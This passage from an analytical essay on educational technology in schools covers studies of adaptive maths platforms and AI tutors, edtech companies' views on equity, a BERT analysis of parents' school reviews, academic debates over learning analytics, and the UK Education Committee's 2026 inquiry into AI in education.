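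One teacher disagreed, saying that colleagues saw technology as extra work but "for me it lessens my load", and thought that better training would change their minds. Survey figures from the Education Policy Institute are also mixed, with 32% of teachers saying that technology supported them extremely well in tracking pupils' progress and 40% in planning lessons. These figures leave out teachers who found it fairly useful. The project's conclusion that technology reorganises teachers' work more than it reduces it is a reasonable description of what teachers reported, but without a record of their hours before and after, an overall saving cannot be ruled out.

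### What companies say, and what the project advises

The team also interviewed people at 33 edtech companies, mostly founders or senior developers. In *Designing EdTech*, Goddard and Bekirsky (2025) report that products usually began when someone noticed a gap in schools, often while working in one. One founder made recorded maths lessons for schools short of teachers. Academic research rarely shaped the first design, because founders found it too remote from practice. They valued it more as support for techniques they had already chosen. Partly to persuade customers, some companies ran A/B tests, which give users different versions of a product and compare the results.

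Most companies asked schools for feedback, though some resisted the changes that teachers and pupils wanted. Even rewording a question could be expensive for a small team that had to make each change by hand.

When the interviewers asked about equity, companies most often talked about affordable access. Others meant adapting to individual needs, raising results or, usually after prompting, avoiding bias. *Equity in EdTech* (2025), Goddard and Bekirsky's second report, adds that most companies could not check whether their products disadvantaged particular groups, because they lacked detailed data about pupils. This is a problem for critics of datafication, because a company that collects less information about children's ethnicity or disabilities protects their privacy but cannot tell whether its software disadvantages some of them.

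The companies also said that schools want better results and value for money, and do not ask for equity. This complicates the idea that companies impose their values on education, since a firm that displays completion rates may be giving headteachers what they asked for. However, the sample favours this kinder picture because the companies volunteered. The Oxford Internet Institute also says the work focused on smaller and independent firms, where it thought change was more likely, so we can learn little from it about Google or Microsoft.

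Under the project's principles, designers should explain why their software puts a pupil in a particular category and stop designing for an imaginary average learner. Schools should look past branding and use their buying power to signal what they want. Policy makers should regulate large technology companies and use funding and procurement to reward products with educational aims. Applying the principles to Strobe Maths might mean opening the teacher's page with the questions that most of the class got wrong. *Ten design proposals for EdTech*, a working paper from the same project, uses the fieldwork in a similar way and reports both positive and negative effects of technology.

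The advice to schools is the least convincing part. Inspectors and parents judge schools largely on results, so schools that use their buying power will mostly ask for products marketed as improving results. Goddard and Bekirsky accept this, and expect equity to remain optional until governments include it in how they measure schools.

### What the trials found

A maths teacher at Hawthorne Park had plotted the number of Strobe Maths assignments pupils completed against their mock exam grades. Pupils who completed more assignments tended to get better grades. But pupils who finish their homework probably differ from those who don't in many other ways, so the graph cannot show that the platform was responsible. A randomised trial addresses this by choosing at random who uses the product, which spreads keen and reluctant pupils evenly between the groups.

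Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, ran such a trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive platform, with pupils aged six to ten in 63 primary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, the English charity that commissioned it, reports that pupils in the Maths-Whizz group made the equivalent of one extra month's progress. Those on free school meals made the equivalent of two extra months' progress. The Maths-Whizz group also showed small gains in confidence and enjoyment. Pupils used the platform for an average of 32 minutes a week instead of the recommended 45 to 60.

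Eedi's *How to raise attainment in mathematics* describes a trial of the company's own homework platform with 2,901 Year 7 pupils in 20 UK secondary schools. After one year, the effect was 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). After two years, Eedi reports, it was 0.30, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to ahead of about 62% of it. An outside evaluator, WhatWorked Education, did the analysis. Most of the comparison schools were already using another maths platform, so the trial is good evidence that Eedi worked better than the alternatives those schools had chosen, but weaker evidence that a platform works better than a textbook and a teacher's marking.

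*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor, for revision in GCSE science. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 2.56 marks higher than those who revised as usual, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. However, 929 pupils took the first test and only 644 took the last, and the comparison group lost a larger share of its pupils (33.2% against 27.7%). The result exaggerates Medly's effect if the pupils missing from that group were mostly strong, and understates it if they were mostly weak.

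These gains are worth having, but they do not establish how edtech affects poorer pupils in general. The Education Endowment Foundation still describes the overall evidence as mixed, and says that effects on disadvantaged pupils are even smaller and less certain. It warns that edtech could widen the gap if it is not implemented carefully. The Maths-Whizz result for pupils on free school meals is an encouraging exception, but it concerns one product in primary schools.

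Eynon's project has its own criticisms of trials. The Oxford Internet Institute says that many have no comparison group, use badly chosen samples or measure success with tests built into the product. In *Reconfiguring EdTech Evidence* (2025), Eynon, Couceiro and Hakimi ask for better studies and for more weight on what teachers know. The three trials above did have comparison groups. But the project also objects that, even in a good trial, an average result in one set of schools may not hold in another, and a test score leaves out much of what happens to pupils. An article for BERA, the British Educational Research Association, adds that a trial cannot establish how a product works, and proposes a "portfolio" of different kinds of evidence.

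A well-designed trial can answer part of this by including interviews, observation and measures other than scores, as the Maths-Whizz trial did with its questions about confidence. But researchers have to decide in advance what to measure, and few would have thought to ask whether pupils were paying each other £5 to do their homework. Ethnography can reveal such things, but it cannot show how common they are or whether pupils would have learned more without the platform. Strobe Maths could raise average scores and still discourage pupils like Jessica. A trial that reported separately on the lowest attainers would help show whether it does.

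### How far this applies to generative AI

Couceiro and colleagues describe Strobe Maths, which the researcher observed between late 2023 and early 2025, as a platform that chooses questions and plays videos. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Designing EdTech for equity* (2026), maths teachers at one of the project's workshops valued instant feedback and progress tracking, but several doubted that changing the difficulty of questions was really personalisation, because it responds to whether an answer is right and ignores the reasoning. A generative AI tutor addresses this weakness because it can also ask why a pupil wrote a particular line and respond to the answer.

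The findings about school rules should apply better to chatbots. A school could just as easily use the whiteboard to show how many minutes pupils spent with a chatbot, and give detentions for too few. The reading problem may get worse, because pupils have to write to a chatbot as well as read its replies. One teacher in the project expected pupils who were still learning English to struggle to phrase their requests. Generative AI also brings risks that observing Strobe Maths could not reveal. Couceiro and colleagues cite research by Warr and Heath in which language models gave the same piece of writing a lower score when its author was described as attending an "inner-city school".

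*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the most relevant trial. In it, 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools got help with maths by typing to a tutor. Pupils whose messages came from Google's LearnLM model did at least as well as those with human tutors on every outcome the team measured. However, an expert tutor checked each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with no more than a character or two changed, and changed further or replaced the rest. The trial did not test how pupils would have done with the drafts as written. At Draymoor, many pupils in the exclusion room needed a tutor, but nobody was free to check an AI tutor's messages.

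## Large-scale data analysis, and the dispute with learning analytics researchers

Eynon criticises datafication but uses machine learning in her own research. With Nabeel Gillani of Northeastern University in Boston, she has analysed discussion forums in online courses and, later, what American parents write about schools. In *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology*, Eynon and Gillani (2025) give three reasons why a critic might use such methods. Large datasets can reveal inequalities that other methods would miss. Policy makers now treat data scientists as the main experts on education, and may listen to critics who use the same terms. Critics who know the methods well can also find new ways to challenge how other people use them.

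Gillani and Eynon (2023) also think that most data scientists look at too small a part of education. In *Understanding and improving social factors in education*, they point out that much of this research tries to improve how individuals learn on digital platforms, while poverty, segregation and family life affect children before they log in. When American schools closed in 2020, data from learning platforms showed that pupils in poorer neighbourhoods were doing much less work online than those in richer ones, a gap that better software alone could not have closed.

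### What parents write about schools

For a study published in 2021, Gillani, Eynon and colleagues collected more than 800,000 reviews by parents of over 110,000 American schools. The reviews came, with permission, from a ratings website meant to help families choose a good school. The researchers matched the schools to two measures from a Stanford University archive: average test scores, and how much each group of pupils improved from year to year. They used census figures for the income and racial make-up of each neighbourhood. They analysed the text with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on books and English Wikipedia, which they trained further on the reviews.

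The language of the reviews correlated with schools' average test scores but not with how much their pupils improved. The reviews would therefore help a parent find a school whose pupils arrive with high marks and make ordinary progress, but would be little help in finding one whose pupils arrive far behind and catch up quickly. Test scores in the United States also correlate with race and income, so parents who rely on reviews may be choosing a school by the race and income of its pupils.

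Schools in cities and schools with richer families were more likely to have reviews. Parents at schools with many pupils on free or reduced-price lunches wrote less about "the pta" (the parent-teacher association) and "emails", while "small school" was typical of reviews from schools with more white pupils. These are correlations, and the researchers did not observe parents choosing schools. The evidence is still strong as a description of what the site offers parents, and nobody could have gathered it by reading a few hundred reviews.

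Eynon and Gillani criticise their own study. The team accepted that school choice was spreading and examined how well reviews inform parents, but did not ask whether families should have to compete for schools. They also measured a school's quality by gains in test scores, because some members thought this a valid measure, policy makers already used it, and the team had to use something. Eynon makes much the same criticism of data systems in her 2022 chapter.

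A better defence of the measure is that, in research cited in the 2023 chapter, pupils from schools with larger gains were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Gains in test scores therefore reflect something that matters to pupils, even if they miss a great deal. This is enough for the main finding to matter, because it is still a problem if reviews fail to reflect how much pupils learn.

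### Redrawing school boundaries

The other project in the 2025 paper tries to change a school system. Many American school districts draw attendance boundaries that determine which school each child goes to, and these often separate pupils by race and income. A district may redraw the boundaries to mix pupils more, but angry parents often stop it. Staff and consultants usually draw the new maps with mapping software. This process is slow, so they consider only a few of the possible plans. Better-off parents then dominate the public consultation.

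A team from two American universities is working with a large district on an alternative. The team first uses computation to find the boundaries with the most room for change. It then works with local organisations to design a platform where families can record what they care about through surveys, voice notes or comments on a map. An algorithm uses those priorities to produce possible boundaries. Families can see which factors the algorithm used and respond again. If parents said that no child should travel more than twenty minutes, the algorithm could search for maps that respect the limit and still reduce segregation. The team also gives extra weight to groups that districts seldom hear from, and knocks on doors to reach them.

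The responses the team has heard so far complicate its aim. Earlier research suggests that marginalised families may gain most from integrated schools, yet some of these families were worried about integration. They feared losing specialist support at their children's current schools, and some wanted a fairer share of resources instead. An algorithm designed only to minimise segregation would have overridden their concerns. The work was still in progress when Eynon and Gillani wrote about it, and they report no boundary changes. So far the project is evidence that computation can help reveal what people disagree about. It is unknown whether it can help get a new map adopted when parents are angry about it.

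### Six considerations

Eynon and Gillani use the two projects to suggest six things critical researchers should attend to: criticality, philosophy, inclusivity, context, classification and responsibility. For criticality, they borrow a distinction from Neil Selwyn. Research is critical "with a small c" when it uses theory and questions its own assumptions, and critical with a capital C when it also aims to promote equality, social justice and democratic participation. They say both projects meet the small-c standard, but only the boundary project meets the capital-C standard.

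For Eynon and Gillani, *philosophy* means being open about a conflict they do not expect anyone to resolve. Data scientists mostly assume they are measuring a reality that exists independently of them, while critical researchers mostly study how people experience and interpret the world. Eynon and Gillani suggest critical realism as one way to work with both. It holds that a real world exists, but that people only know it from a particular position.

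*Inclusivity* covers whose views researchers put first, how they obtain data and consent, and who is on the team. *Context* concerns how researchers interpret their findings. In the reviews study, parents at richer, whiter schools mentioned "special needs" more often. Some American researchers think special education segregates disadvantaged pupils, and others think too few of them get the help they need. The count supports neither view, and the team wished it had interviews to explain it. *Classification* means questioning the categories in the data, such as race or school quality. *Responsibility* ranges from documenting how researchers chose their data and models to limiting the work's environmental impact.

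These questions are sensible, but most ask researchers to reflect and explain themselves, which a team could do without changing its plans. Inclusivity is the most demanding, because it affects who takes part and what the algorithm is designed to achieve. Eynon and Gillani also concede that both projects are American and reflect a Western view of knowledge.

### Selwyn's challenge and the replies

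Researchers in AIED and learning analytics have had to answer criticism from both Eynon and Selwyn. In a 2023 article on the AIED community's "knowledge tradition", Eynon connected the field with what John Furlong and Geoff Whitty call the New Science of Education. Researchers in this tradition concentrate on learning outcomes and use methods from the natural sciences to measure what improves them. Eynon and Gillani place learning analytics in the same tradition. They object that researchers in both fields mainly study how individuals learn and leave out questions about power and justice.

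Selwyn, a professor at Monash University who has studied educational technology since 1995, made a blunter case to the learning analytics community at its own conference in 2018. He argued that there are "not enough data points in the world" to capture who a student is or how a school works. He also rejected the idea that learning analytics is a neutral tool that people can use well or badly. *Critical Data Studies, Abstraction and Learning Analytics* (Buckingham Shum, 2019) introduces the published version of the talk and four replies from people in the field.

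Carolyn Rosé answered that every discipline simplifies, including those that rely on interviews and observation, because people have limited attention and "must reduce in order to comprehend". Alfred Essa called Selwyn an "educational romantic" and brought up Funes, a character in a Borges story who remembers every detail he sees and so can hardly think in general terms. Essa agreed that no dataset captures a whole student, but denied that statistics only take things away. Good statistics can sharpen what we see, as in the reviews study, where separating test scores from progress revealed something that the parents' own words did not.

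This is the researchers' best answer, and it refutes the claim that turning education into data is wrong in itself. An ethnographer who sums up a term of lessons as "a focus on completion" has left out nearly everything too. But unlike the ethnographer's summary, the categories in an adaptive platform are used to set pupils' work, and pupils rarely get to dispute them. Eynon's criticism is mainly about who chooses the categories and what schools may do with them, which the need for abstraction doesn't settle.

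The two sides disagree less about neutrality than they seem to. Rebecca Ferguson replied that data can both entrench and expose inequality. Buckingham Shum accepts that software carries its designers' values, but thinks those values can change. He argues that calling the tools inherently harmful would hand them over to people with more power and less understanding of teaching. Ferguson also compared Selwyn's concerns with six ethical challenges that researchers in the field had listed in 2016, including informed consent and the duty to act. She concluded that researchers who work on ethics already knew about most of his concerns, and revised the list where he had added something. Paul Prinsloo was more sympathetic and supported Selwyn's view that numbers are always reductive.

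Buckingham Shum, for his part, complains that critics find fault with systems but leave others to build better ones. Selwyn did end with constructive recommendations, but he also suggested that universities had less reason to develop learning analytics now that companies made most of the products. Buckingham Shum found this surprising from a critic of those companies. He wants academics to keep building prototypes, partly to expose the weaknesses of commercial dashboards that have little basis in teaching.

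Gillani and Eynon's 2023 chapter cites a review by Ferguson and Doug Clow that found very little evidence on how learning analytics helps teaching and learning. Few of the reviewed studies reported negative effects, which may mean that researchers prefer to publish positive results. AIED researchers have stronger evidence, because experiments with tutoring systems have mostly found gains in grades and test scores.

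Selwyn has since debated these questions with Dragan Gasevic, a data scientist and one of the founders of learning analytics. *The datafication of higher education* (Gasevic and Selwyn, 2020) contains six months of their emails. They argue over whether data represents students fairly and how far to trust its predictions, and they look for points of agreement. They discuss universities, where students are adults and usually have more say over the systems they use than schoolchildren do.

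### Using the methods, or refusing them

Eynon and Selwyn share much of their criticism of edtech, and they co-wrote the 2026 editorial warning against repeating companies' hype. They differ more over how researchers should respond. Selwyn stresses what data cannot capture, and in 2019 doubted that universities still needed to develop analytics. Eynon wants academics to take these methods back from companies and use them for public purposes, which puts her nearer to Buckingham Shum on this question.

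Neither Eynon nor Selwyn wants schools to give up technology altogether. Eynon says people should be able to reject a particular system. Selwyn told MPs, in evidence to the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026), that several countries were taking screens out of classrooms. He worried that schools would "swing all the way back to nothing" and lose some of the benefits.

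However, Selwyn has written in favour of *digital degrowth*, which means deliberately using less digital technology, partly because of the technology's environmental impact. Eynon and Gillani apply the idea within a research project. They suggest using a model that is good enough instead of the most advanced one, and running it on a local computer instead of in the cloud. This makes a study less wasteful, but someone who took degrowth further would first ask whether the study needed a model.

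Eynon and Gillani acknowledge that many critical researchers would object to this use of machine learning. By adopting it, these researchers might say, critics reinforce the idea that only large datasets count as evidence, which is what the companies want everyone to believe. Governments could then take the findings they like and ignore the politics behind them. Eynon and Gillani even ask whether they are "being duped by the 'magic' of AI". They reply that hardly anyone in education has worked out in detail what a critical use of these methods would look like, and that universities and governments are writing AI into research policy anyway. They conclude that the work is worth pursuing, but leave open whether critics should want a critical computational social science at all.

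That is a reason to experiment, but the danger remains. Their own study of reviews used test-score gains partly because policy makers did, which is a mild case of what the objectors fear. The boundary project is better protected because families can change what the algorithm optimizes for, though the district could still pick the map it likes and present it as the community's choice. But if critics leave this work to others, people with less interest in inequality will decide what to measure.

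### The parliamentary inquiry of 2026

The dispute reached the UK Parliament in February 2026, when the House of Commons Education Committee opened an inquiry into AI and edtech. Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, had called AI potentially the "biggest boost for education in the last 500 years", as Computer Weekly's *MPs launch inquiry into use of tech in education* reports. But POST, Parliament's research office, found little robust evidence on how well AI-related teaching works, and relatively little research from English schools.

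Eynon's team sent written evidence based on its fieldwork. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New evidence submission* (2026), the team warned that technology could widen inequalities, that many products have little evidence behind them, and that too few people examine the values and biases built into these products. It also noted that schools differ in their equipment and in how much freedom teachers have, and asked that people in education decide how and why they use technology.

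Selwyn and Rose Luckin appeared before the MPs together on 7 July. Luckin, an emerita professor at University College London who also runs a consultancy on AI in education, said decades of research show that older, well-designed AI tutors can help pupils learn, but the evidence for chatbots is much looser. She added that even a good tool needs staff who know how to use it. Selwyn described research in Australia in which a vocal minority of teachers had found ways to save time with AI, while most had not. Teachers who used it did a lot of unseen work to adapt its output to their classes. He compared AI tutors to supermarket self-checkouts, where staff run around to keep the machines going.

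Selwyn and Luckin disagreed most about evidence. Selwyn said that too many things affect a classroom for researchers to isolate the effect of technology, and called the rush of studies claiming that generative AI boosts learning "pseudoscientific at best". That goes too far, since randomised trials such as the Maths-Whizz one can isolate this effect. Selwyn was more convincing when he said that success in a few classrooms may not carry over to a whole school system. Luckin wanted researchers to find faster ways to produce robust evidence, since the technology changes so quickly. Eynon's team, which has also asked for better studies, is closer to Luckin here.

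They largely agreed about disadvantage. Selwyn said there was no quick fix and that poorer pupils need investment in people, time and resources. Luckin had believed for most of her academic career that AI would break down barriers, but told the MPs that "it is not rolling out that way at the moment". Another witness, David Monis-Weston of the non-profit organisation Purposeful Ventures, said that many promising early studies of AI tutors had counted only the children who used them properly. He worried that schools unable to recruit specialist teachers would get an AI tutor instead.

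Eynon gave evidence on 8 September, alongside an education researcher, a teaching union official and a teacher trainer. In *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*, Jordan (2026) reports that witnesses called the government's guidance "quite laissez-faire" and said that teachers wanted clearer rules. They also thought it was too early to say whether AI would reduce workload in the long term. Two weeks later the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said that schools "urgently need" a framework for AI, according to Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026).

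The third hearing, on 20 October, included Sandra Leaton Gray of University College London. Soon afterwards, Leaton Gray (2026) argued in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* that England has spent 15 years getting better at testing whether interventions work, and that better evidence is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. In early November the Education Committee listed no further hearings and had not yet published a report.
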